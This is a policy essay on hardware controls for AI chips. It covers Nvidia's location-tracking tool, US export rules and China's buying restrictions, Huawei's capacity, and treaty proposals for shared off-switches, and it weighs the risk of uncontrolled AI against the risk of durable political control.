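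The tool supports attestation only for Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It collects data from the H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation, but can't confirm that chip's identity with a signature in the same way. This leaves a gap, because smugglers have good reason to want H100s. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communication delays to judge location. Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during an audit.

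The cloud company and Nvidia can therefore see some of the data, as can BIS during an audit. Nvidia hasn't published limits on what else it may do with the records. It sells chips to these companies and has some reason to care which of them are growing, so a neocloud might reasonably ask for such limits.

Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and no penalty for refusing. The Megaspeed case suggests that Nvidia could stop selling to firms that refuse. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after somebody blocked some of its attempts to inspect shipments. A neocloud's business depends on having recent chips, so losing its supplier could ruin it within a few years, even though nobody would have touched the chips it already owned. Firms may also have a reason to cooperate. The sales chief whom Martin interviewed said his firm would gladly promise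 to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

The tool covers over 100,000 chips. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia had supplied at least 9 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, so even if each tracked chip were as powerful as three H100s, the tool would cover only about 3% of that capacity. The new requirement will raise the share, but it leaves out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. Megaspeed would probably have had to install the tool, but the shell company with 2,400 chips might have avoided doing so by not offering to rent them out.

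### From finding chips to stopping them

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 to revive the half of his proposal that Congress left out. It would require licences for operating advanced chips, and each chip would have to check its licence before it could work. His party will control both houses, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

Foster wanted both tracking and a way to disable chips before the Chip Security Act existed, and he described them together in May 2025. His plan is stronger evidence that some supporters see tracking as one part of a larger programme than that tracking creates demand for further controls. Buyers who fear lasting control may not care much about the difference, since the result could be the same.

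Tracking could also strengthen the case for a switch. Suppose 5,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre stop answering pings, and investigators later find them in Shenzhen. BIS could prosecute the smugglers and blacklist the companies, but the chips would keep running, even under the Chip Security Act. Each case like this would help Foster's bill. But if tracking deterred smugglers, there would be fewer such cases and less reason to want a switch. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, because compulsory tracking has barely begun.

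A tracking law would make it easier to introduce some parts of a switch that stops chips. A region lock, for example, could use the same landmark servers, ownership records and officials. But Fleet Intelligence can only read data, so to stop a chip, Nvidia would have to write and sign new firmware, and owners would have to install it.

Within a year of Nvidia offering tracking as an option, it became compulsory for one group of customers, and BIS began to ask about use as well as location. Over the same period, Congress weakened its bill. The record since 2025 therefore shows some expansion of controls, but not an automatic slide towards disabling chips. It is hard to tell how much of this expansion would have happened without the Megaspeed crisis and the election, because Nvidia was under heavy pressure to offer Congress something.

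Nvidia offered Fleet Intelligence because the software already existed and was running on over 100,000 chips, so a press release was enough to announce the change. Nvidia says its chips have no off-switch, so it could not have made one compulsory that week. If a future generation came with an optional licence check, perhaps as protection against theft, that check could become compulsory just as quickly after the next scandal. Anyone who wants chip tracking to stay separate from the ability to disable chips should watch which features chip makers build at least as closely as the clause about kill switches.

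## How China and other buyers respond

A built-in control works only on chips that people buy. If a foreign government suspects, even wrongly, that an American chip can track or disable its computers, it can tell its companies to buy something else, and the control then has no effect in that country. In 2025 Chinese officials steered companies away from an Nvidia chip over alleged back doors (hidden ways in for outsiders) without showing that the chip had any.

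### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The US government banned its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, according to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews republished. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over fears that outsiders could track the H20 and turn it off remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

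According to the translations in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* and heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the regulator cited as evidence American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American AI experts' statements that the technology for tracking and remotely shutting down Nvidia's chips was mature. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) linked the lawmakers' demand to Senator Cotton's bill, the Chip Security Act.

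Both points had some basis. Congress was considering the bill, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan had told officials to explore location checks on advanced chips. CNAS and Petrie had also argued that Nvidia's existing security features could support licences. But these concerned what engineers could build or what politicians wanted. In its statement, the regulator didn't name a flaw, a firmware version or a test in which anyone had accessed an H20 remotely.

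Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The denial is believable, because a discovered back door would cost the company far more than it could gain from one. But customers can't verify it, because they can't inspect the whole design, and Nvidia signs the firmware, so it could add a control later. Fleet Intelligence, which came a few months later, wasn't a back door, since customers install it themselves. It did show that the regulator's suspicion about tracking was technically realistic.

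Citing security concerns, Chinese officials told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Nvidia, which had promised its Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, then halted production, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

### What Beijing lets companies buy

Beijing had motives besides security. It also stopped its biggest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for the Chinese market, and claimed that Chinese chips were now as good, according to the article on SoylentNews. That claim is an argument for protecting domestic industry, and it would apply even to an American chip that raised no security concerns.

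In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the same mixture of motives shaped China's rules for buying it. In January 2026 Chinese officials told some companies to buy the chip only when "necessary", without defining the word, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that China would bar its army, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned firms from using the H200 for security reasons. Officials were also considering a quota requiring H200 buyers to buy Chinese chips too.

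The US Commerce Department cleared ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but they held back after guidance from Beijing. The US government takes a share of H200 revenue, and to collect it legally it needs the chips to pass through US territory. One of Beijing's worries was that someone could introduce hidden vulnerabilities on the way, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

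China relented slightly in July 2026, letting companies apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, though the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of training chips without giving up self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). This arrangement makes sense if Beijing's concern is an off switch inside Chinese data centres, because the companies get the computing power without China coming to depend on the hardware.

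The 600,000 or so H200s stored in Hong Kong were still there in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200-class chips to China and gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue. Nvidia is not counting on any revenue from data-centre processors in China for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to Mathur (2026), *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

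Chinese companies seem much keener on Nvidia's chips than their government is. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that US rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. A built-in control would probably not deter these buyers, but their government could use it as a reason to stop them from buying.

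### Chinese chips against Nvidia's

Huawei, which makes China's most powerful AI chips, plans to produce about 750,000 of its latest model in 2026, which is far below demand, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

Even if each of those chips were as fast as an H100, a year's production would equal only 5% of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide. But Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China has about 2 million, so a year of Huawei's output could increase China's total by more than a third.

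Assessments of quality differ widely:

- The Journal puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips.
- James's headline has Chinese chips cornering the home market.
- Ansari cites one researcher who calls China "generations behind" in key parts of chip manufacturing, and another who thinks Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. A third considers Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades" away.

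Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. A country whose factories are ten years behind can still supply most of its own market, especially if its government limits imports. Huawei can also make up for slower chips by linking more of them together. It claims that its largest clusters, with hundreds of thousands of chips, approach the performance of the best American hardware. Its main site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American data centre, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's published plans also put the two chips due in 2027 behind Nvidia's best.

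China could do without American chips much sooner for answering users' questions than for training leading models. Beijing already wants firms to use Chinese processors to answer questions. For training, the Journal reports that the top Chinese laboratories still depend on Nvidia, particularly in the early stages. DeepSeek is trying to train its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips instead. If that succeeds, individual laboratories could manage without Nvidia within a year or two, but the country as a whole would probably be short of good chips for much longer than that. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited how people can use its chatbot in order to free computing power for training.

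Other countries have less choice than China. Since Huawei can't meet demand at home, it is unlikely to have many chips to export in the next few years. The main alternatives to Nvidia, from AMD, Google and Amazon, are American too, so Congress could impose the same controls on them.

### Buyers outside China

So far, governments outside China have mostly reacted to their dependence on American technology in general. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, a think-tank commentary, describes what several of them are doing:

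- Gulf states signed multi-billion-dollar deals during Trump's visit in May 2025 that tied access to Nvidia chips to investment and security guarantees. Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, HUMAIN, was part of them.
- India has a $1.25 billion programme for national computing capacity. Nvidia's data-centre business earns about 86 times as much in a single quarter.
- The European Union is funding its own computing centres, called AI Factories, to rely less on American cloud companies.

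As Ereli describes them, none of these policies is a response to built-in controls. He argues that a country that secures chips by aligning with Washington becomes more dependent on it. On that view, the Gulf states have already accepted a supplier that can cut them off, and a built-in control would let it do so faster.

Explicit objections to off-switches come from commentators. In India, Sharma warns that a chipmaker under export-control orders could shut down a defence system's processors while the system is in use. The newspaper labels this his personal view, and India's government was meanwhile discussing closer AI cooperation with the United States at a summit in November. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid raises practical questions about how European cloud firms would handle Nvidia's verification, but it doesn't represent the EU.

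The cloud firms that have to run Fleet Intelligence have a strong reason to accept it, because Nvidia's official partners get preferred access to scarce chips. Before Nvidia made the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, it had already required Southeast Asian firms to enrol if they wanted to become partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The wider requirement dates only from 30 November, so it is too early to tell whether any firm will refuse.

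The new American rule on renting chips has had a quicker effect. Bankers are reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore firm that was going to supply ByteDance, the Journal reports. Chinese companies are looking for data centres in Europe and the United States to use through local entities with no obvious link to China. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing was defending its companies' access to American chips abroad while keeping most American chips out of the mainland.

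### The closing window

American law can impose controls on most of the world's AI chips only while a few firms under US or allied jurisdiction design and make them. In a feasibility study, Ansari warns that this concentration may last only about as long as the controls would take to develop and spread. The study cites an estimate of five and a half to eight years for that.

If chipmakers started in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If they waited for the first assessment under the Chip Security Act, due at the end of 2028 according to the June text, the controls would be widespread between mid-2034 and the end of 2036. A country that was ten years behind in 2026 could reach today's American standard by then, or sooner.

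This problem affects location checks less, since a firmware update might take only six months, according to an IAPS estimate that Transformer reports. The time limit matters most for licences and off-switches built into the silicon.

Older chips, which lack the control, make the wait longer. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has the control. After four years the older chips would provide only a sixteenth of the total, but that would still be a large amount of computing power. If the older stock were 15 million H100 equivalents and a reckless developer acquired 1% of it, those 150,000 H100 equivalents could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations a month, on the assumptions used earlier for the licensing example. That is above the reporting threshold in the revoked American executive order. Some old chips would have broken down by then, but a buyer who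 wanted to avoid controls would have a strong reason to keep them running.

Nobody knows when the window will close, and Ansari gives no date. TSMC still had more than 70% of contract chipmaking in mid-2026, so manufacturing doesn't yet appear to be spreading out.

Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export rules backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones let smuggling continue. Whether strict rules would backfire this way in China depends on whether its leaders have already decided to develop their own chips. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Journal that they had. Rui Ma, who runs a research firm on Chinese technology, thought tighter restrictions could make Chinese companies take chip development more seriously, though she expected progress to be slow.

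Events in 2026 fit Kuiken's view better. Washington loosened its rules on the H200, a chip with no known off-switch, and Beijing still restricted purchases. Leaving controls out of future chips would therefore probably not win China back. The risk of losing buyers is more serious in undecided countries such as India, where a compulsory switch could strengthen the case for a domestic or Chinese alternative.

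### What a second supplier changes

When buyers stop using American chips, the built-in controls no longer restrict some of the people they were meant for. The United States could use chip licences to stop a company in Kuala Lumpur, but not a secret military programme in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei chips. People who mainly fear uncontrolled AI development should therefore count Chinese self-sufficiency in chips as a serious loss, because the states best able to do without American chips are also among those best able to build dangerous AI.

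For people who mainly fear durable control, a second supplier offers some protection. In the earlier example, where a country lost its chips after refusing a trade deal, the threat would be weaker if Huawei had chips to sell. It would still exist, because a licence can lapse within a week, while replacing 50,000 chips would take about 7% of Huawei's planned output for 2026 and engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's hardware. A rival supplier protects a country much better if it has had time to prepare than if it has to switch in a crisis.

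Chinese chips could also contain controls that serve Beijing. The Journal's account of Huawei's plans covers speed, numbers and release dates, so it isn't evidence either way. Beijing needs such controls less at home, where it already decides which companies may import H200s and asks them why they want them. Controls in exported chips would be more useful to it, for the same reasons they would be useful to Washington. If Huawei signs its chips' firmware as Nvidia does, Beijing could order the company to add controls after the chips are sold.

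A country could then buy half its chips from each side, so that neither key holder could stop more than half of its computing. But a company that one side cut off for refusing safety tests could apply to the other, and the two governments might compete for customers by checking them less strictly.

To close that gap, the United States and China would have to agree on common rules, and the quarrel over chips makes this harder. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the two governments were due to hold their first AI dialogue on safety when the November dispute broke out, and that disagreement over hardware might affect it. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its member states and can't shut down a nuclear plant remotely. Beijing might accept chips whose past use can be verified, especially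 if its own engineers helped design the check. It is much less likely to accept a shutdown switch under foreign control, since it has already blocked purchases of a chip that nobody had shown to contain one.

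## When the same control helps and when it harms

China would probably refuse a shutdown switch controlled by the United States, but it might consider one under a treaty that bound both countries. Several groups want governments to prepare for such a treaty so that they could slow or stop dangerous AI development everywhere at once. Opponents fear that whoever enforced it would never give up that power.

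### What a worldwide pause would need from chips

Rivals would soon overtake a country that stopped alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. (Superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at every mental task.) If the United States and China paused together, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Nearly every country would therefore have to stop, and each government would want proof that the others had.

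Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would use chips to provide this proof. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Under the licensing example's assumptions, the 10,000-chip cluster would reach the banned size in about three days, while 16 H100s would need almost five years. But those 16 would pass the lower limit in 18 days, so small owners could still do some training that needs approval outside monitored buildings. The ban is strict by present standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

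Built-in controls come late in this plan. Intelligence agencies and police would first find the chips, using sales records, power consumption and informants. Owners would then move them to monitored buildings, where inspectors with permanent physical access would check how they were used. Features inside the chips would later take over some of the checking. Scher and colleagues don't trust remote checks on chips that nobody has found, because the owner could refuse to update the firmware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from MIRI, favours building an "Off Switch", meaning an ability to halt AI development, which inspectors could provide without any special circuit.

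Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose more extensive controls. Their chips would check their own location, need regular authorisation, connect only to approved chips, and require special permission to switch from running AI models to training them. These features are aimed at terrorist groups and small "pariah states" that might get hold of smuggled chips. The great powers would instead deter each other with the threat of sabotage. Each would know that its rivals might hack, or as a last resort bomb, any AI project that threatened to dominate them. This deterrence needs no built-in controls, and the paper mentions "joint off-switches" between states only in passing.

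In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the full text, which never mentions chips or hardware. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, added that the world needed the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". The letter is good evidence that many people who build AI want the option of slowing down, but it is not evidence of whether they would want an off-switch in the chips.

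The AI Futures Project makes the clearest demand for a switch in *AI 2040*, a scenario published the same summer. In it, a deal called Plan A between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, explains that software in the chips would eventually let either government halt the work in data centres at any time. Until the software was ready, the two countries would use cruder off-switches.

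### The danger in whoever enforces it

People who fear durable control often agree that AI may be dangerous. They object that the rules would have to be severe to work, and that nearly everyone would come to depend on the chips, so the enforcers would have enormous power.

AI could also make such power harder to remove. A ruler who stays in office illegally has always needed soldiers, police and officials to obey him, and enough refusals could bring him down. If AI could do much of their work, he would need far fewer of them. If he also decided who could use AI chips, his opponents would have no comparable tools. Some critics think the resulting tyranny could last indefinitely and be worse than no human future.

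Supporters often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already track closely. Critics reply that uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have thousands of uses, so a regulator looking for the few dangerous ones has to examine the users' work. Cryptographic proofs could weaken this objection, but they still take far too much computation to use for training.

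In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Jai Vipra expects governments to extend the controls to other purposes. Her example is facial recognition, which police may introduce to find missing children and end up using for mass surveillance. She also doubts that controls would build trust between states, because the United States could secretly make some chips without them and other countries couldn't be sure it hadn't. She argues that countries need some trust before they sign agreements, and can't expect the agreements to create it.

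Vipra's most serious objection is that controls could fail at their purpose and still do harm. If the controls pushed China into making its own chips, they would no longer restrain China, but governments and companies elsewhere would keep their new power over everyone still buying controlled chips.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is much more likely to end in authoritarian rule. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, leaving one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse by dividing control among several states, defining the powers narrowly and making their use public. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes power will stay widely spread if governments do nothing. The argument depends on superintelligence being fairly close, though, and it supports a halt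 in general more than a switch in every chip.

The essay defending Plan A compares its chip rules with American rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register, accept inspections and record their sales. Those rules annoy doctors and patients a great deal but haven't led to a dictatorship. The comparison works well for registering and inspecting chips but less well for halting them, because drug regulators can't disable pills that people already have.

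The same essay concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt only the parts of Plan A that concentrate power. It might ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but drop the requirement that companies publish their research. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that every plan that limits its own enforcers has an almost identical version without the limits, which the enforcers would prefer. One of Plan A's writers answers that every other proposal has the same weakness, and that Plan A would at least give more companies in more countries access to the best AI. There is some risk of tyranny with any plan and also with no plan, so the size of each risk matters.

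### When a control is worth having

A simple condition shows what the two sides would have to estimate. A control is worth having if

*r* × *U* > *D* × *v*

Here *U* is the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled development, and *r* is the share of that chance that the control removes. *D* is how much the control raises the chance of durable control. *v* is how bad durable control would be compared with the catastrophe, so *v* = 1 means they are equally bad.

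As an invented example, let *U* and *r* both be 10%, so the control removes one percentage point of risk. Suppose that a single key holder has the 20% chance of capture used in the earlier examples, and that a capture has a 15% chance of becoming permanent. Then *D* is 0.2 × 0.15, or 3%. The control is worth having only if *v* is below 1/3, that is, for someone who thinks durable control is less than a third as bad as the catastrophe.

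If four of seven independent key holders must sign, the chance of capture falls to 3.3%, *D* falls to about 0.5%, and the break-even value of *v* rises to about 2. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should reject the chip with one key holder and accept the chip with seven. But if four of the seven always acted together, the result would be the same as with one key holder.

The answer also depends heavily on how dangerous uncontrolled AI is:

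| Chance of catastrophe from uncontrolled development (*U*) | Break-even *v* with one key holder | Break-even *v* with four of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 10 |

Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad would accept even a switch with a single key holder at 50%, but neither arrangement at 2%. Two people could therefore agree about every technical detail of a chip and about how bad dictatorship is, and still disagree about the chip. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, but there is no reliable way to measure it.

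Adding key holders could also make the control less effective. Seven governments may argue for months about whether to stop a project that one agency would have stopped in a day. If this reduced *r* from 10% to 4%, the break-even *v* for the four-of-seven arrangement would fall from 2 to 0.8. Someone with a *v* of 1 would then no longer want the arrangement.

The same condition can account for the reply that a treaty would also prevent tyranny. Suppose the chance of durable control through AI is already 10%, and the chip control cuts that chance by a tenth by stopping some of the projects that would have led there. This takes one percentage point off *D*. With one key holder, *D* falls from 3% to 2% and the break-even *v* rises to 1/2. With four of seven, *D* falls from 0.5% to minus 0.5%, so the chip control makes both outcomes less likely. In that case, even someone who cared only about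 preventing durable control should want it.

A control that passes isn't necessarily the best choice. Suppose location checks remove 2% of *U* but create a *D* of 0.1%. Their break-even *v* is also 2, the same as for the switch with seven holders. If *v* is 1, however, the switch reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points and the location checks by only 0.1. Someone who doubted that the seven holders were independent might still choose the location checks, because that choice would do much less harm if it turned out to be wrong.

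The condition leaves out ordinary drawbacks, such as more expensive chips and hospitals that lose computing power by accident. It also treats the two dangers as separate, although a group could use an unchecked AI project to gain lasting control.

### Controls that make uncontrolled AI more likely

A control can also make *r* negative, so that even someone who cares only about preventing uncontrolled development should reject it.

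Suppose that six of the ten percentage points in *U* come from projects that depend on controlled chips, and four come from states that could make or hide their own. The control cuts the six points to five, but it alarms the other states, which speed up their secret programmes or put more money into chip factories. If their four points rise to five, the total is still ten, and if they rise to six, the control has made the world more dangerous. Vipra expects this kind of reaction, and Beijing's behaviour over the H20 suggests that suspicion alone could start one. In China's case, though, the reaction may already have happened, and if so, a control would cause less additional harm.

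Restrictions also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 150,000 H100 equivalents would have about 1% of Epoch AI's world total. If a treaty shut down 90% of the other chips, the project would have about a tenth as much computing power as everyone else combined. If the treaty shut down 99%, the two would be about equal. A pause that missed this project could put the least trustworthy developer in the lead. This is one reason Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips instead of waiting for new, controlled chips to outnumber them.

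Another problem with a shared switch, according to the critique of Plan A, is that the plan explains in detail how each country could cripple the other's computing but says very little about how they should settle a dispute before doing so. In the plan's scenario, the American and Chinese presidents yell at each other and then reach an agreement. Somebody might also use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, for example, China might gain by triggering a shutdown on both sides.

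Nuclear deterrence is clearer in this respect because radar can detect a missile in the air. No instrument can detect that an AI project has become dangerous, and experts would probably disagree about whether it had. If each of two governments independently had the illustrative 20% chance of coming under the control of someone who would misuse the switch, the chance of this happening to at least one of them would be 36%.

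One of Plan A's writers replied that even an agreement with few procedures would be better than none. That may be right if the alternative is an unlimited race. Each country can already sabotage the other's data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and using an off switch in the chips is less likely to start a war than firing a missile. But a government might also be quicker to use the switch because it kills nobody.

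### Controls that leave people freer

For someone who fears lasting control, much depends on what would happen without the switch. A licence gives the key holder a new power over the buyer if the alternative is free trade in ordinary chips, but if the alternative is an export ban, it lets the buyer get chips that the ban would block.

Suppose Washington distrusts a country and would sell it H100s only with licences. If the country bought 50,000 and the licences later stopped, it would be roughly where it was under the ban, except that it would have spent the money and might have neglected its own chip industry. Spreading chips to more countries also makes it harder for two or three states to monopolise AI.

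That gain exists only if the US government relaxes its bans when licences become available, and the evidence for such a bargain is still weak. People who fear uncontrolled development would also not want the bans relaxed unless the locks were very reliable. If owners could break the locks after a year, a country that Washington distrusted, perhaps with good reason, would have 50,000 powerful chips without working locks.

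Features in the chip could also replace harsher forms of surveillance. In the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first be with the chips almost constantly, and chip features would later allow more kinds of use with fewer inspections. Plan A would use taps on the optical cables to give governments access to data passing in and out of chips. The critique's concern is that governments could read almost everything people asked an AI system, at a time when most work depended on AI.

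Plan A does include a promise that companies won't keep consumers' conversations. According to the critique, the full promise covers computing equivalent to at most 100,000 H100s worldwide, while up to 100 billion H100 equivalents would run without any such promise. Plan A's proponents also have a detailed plan to stop states from leaving the deal, but no similar plan to make governments respect privacy. The same writer replied that the deal would still work with much more private computing. A chip that could prove the size of a training run without revealing anything else would help make that possible.

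But a government could adopt the chip feature and keep the older surveillance. Nvidia kept its site inspections when it made its tracking tool compulsory for foreign cloud firms. An agreement that introduced chip features to reduce surveillance would need to specify which inspections or cable taps had to end, and when.

### The powers that states already have

Governments can stop much AI work without controls in the chip. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials had found similar capabilities in it. Both cases concerned access to finished models, not training, and involved American companies that obey American law, which are the easiest to stop.

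Most governments have further means of stopping computing on their own territory, although the legal procedures vary. A switch would add more in some places than in others:

| Where the chips are | What a government can already do | What a switch would add |
|---|---|---|
| Rented from a cloud firm at home | Order the firm to close the account | Very little |
| The user's own building at home | Order the user to stop, cut the power or send the police | Speed, and fewer people who could refuse or talk about it |
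| A friendly country | Ask its government for help, or threaten to stop selling chips | A way to stop chips already sold |
| A hostile country or an unknown place | Spy, sabotage or attack | A stop when the licences run out, if the owner can't break the lock |

A government could stop the newspaper group's chips faster by withholding a licence than by cutting the electricity or sending the police. Cutting the electricity would also cut power to the offices, and the power company's staff would know. The newspaper could then bring in a generator. If it owns 100 H100s, they draw 70 kilowatts, excluding cooling. If the government sent the police, some officers might refuse and others might talk to reporters. To withhold a licence, one official would only have to leave a request unanswered.

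The table also shows why the two ideas of success conflict most over foreign chips. A switch adds most to a government's power in places where the government has no police, which is also where the switch would be most useful against a reckless project. Kellerman calls American tracking and disablement of chips "an enormous transfer of power to one actor". A switch adds less at home in both respects. A government can already stop a known company from training a dangerous model, so the main effect of a domestic switch would be to let it act without people who might object.

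Ereli uses a distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Whoever runs a hub that others must use can watch everyone who passes through it and can cut off anyone they choose. The United States can already do some of both with chips, through export licences and the companies that dominate cloud computing. Location checks would let it watch more closely, and usage licences would let it cut off owners who already have their chips.

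The essay defending Plan A argues that the plan's rules would add little to existing ones. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check the identity of their customers and of their customers' customers, certify the physical security of the sites, and send the chips to an independent laboratory for testing. These rules are conditions for selling certain chips to China and don't apply to every data centre. They show that a government can demand a lot of information about chips without provoking much public debate, but they don't let anyone halt a chip.

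### Whether the power would last

The 15% chance that a capture becomes permanent is the least certain number in the earlier example, and it depends partly on how often owners replace their chips.

Suppose a hostile group takes over a signing key but not the company that makes the chips, and the company gives its new chips a different key. If the world's computing power doubles every year, the captured chips would supply at most an eighth of it after three years, and owners would eventually throw them away. The group's power would fade unless it also captured the new key.

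If the group also controls the manufacturer, replacing old chips helps it, because the captured key controls every new chip and the older chips that nobody controls soon supply only a small share of total computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues favour replacement when the key holder is trustworthy, because each generation of chips can have better security, which makes unauthorised use harder.

Regular replacement of chips also gives legislators a chance to change their minds. A parliament could forbid the control in next year's chips, and within a few years most computing would be free of it, if the parliament still had the power to pass such a law. But those few years could be long enough for a government to make its rule permanent, by silencing its opponents to win an election or by building a surveillance system that didn't depend on the licences.

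An agreement between states can also break down while its technology still works. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. A shared switch is supposed to provide that reason, because a state that left could lose its chips. That threat would be weak against a state that had meanwhile built enough chips of its own.

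The safety benefit is likely to shrink over time. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI ability by a factor of three each year. Their limit of 16 H100s outside monitored buildings would have to fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years to give the same protection. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

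They therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This might keep the chip limits useful for longer, but it would shift much of the surveillance from machines to people.

The same trend would undermine an exemption for small users. If regulators exempted clusters of fewer than 100,000 H100s and cut that limit to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms, the newspaper group's 100 chips would need a licence after a little over six years. If they left the limit unchanged, 100 unlicensed H100s could by then train a model that takes 100,000 today.
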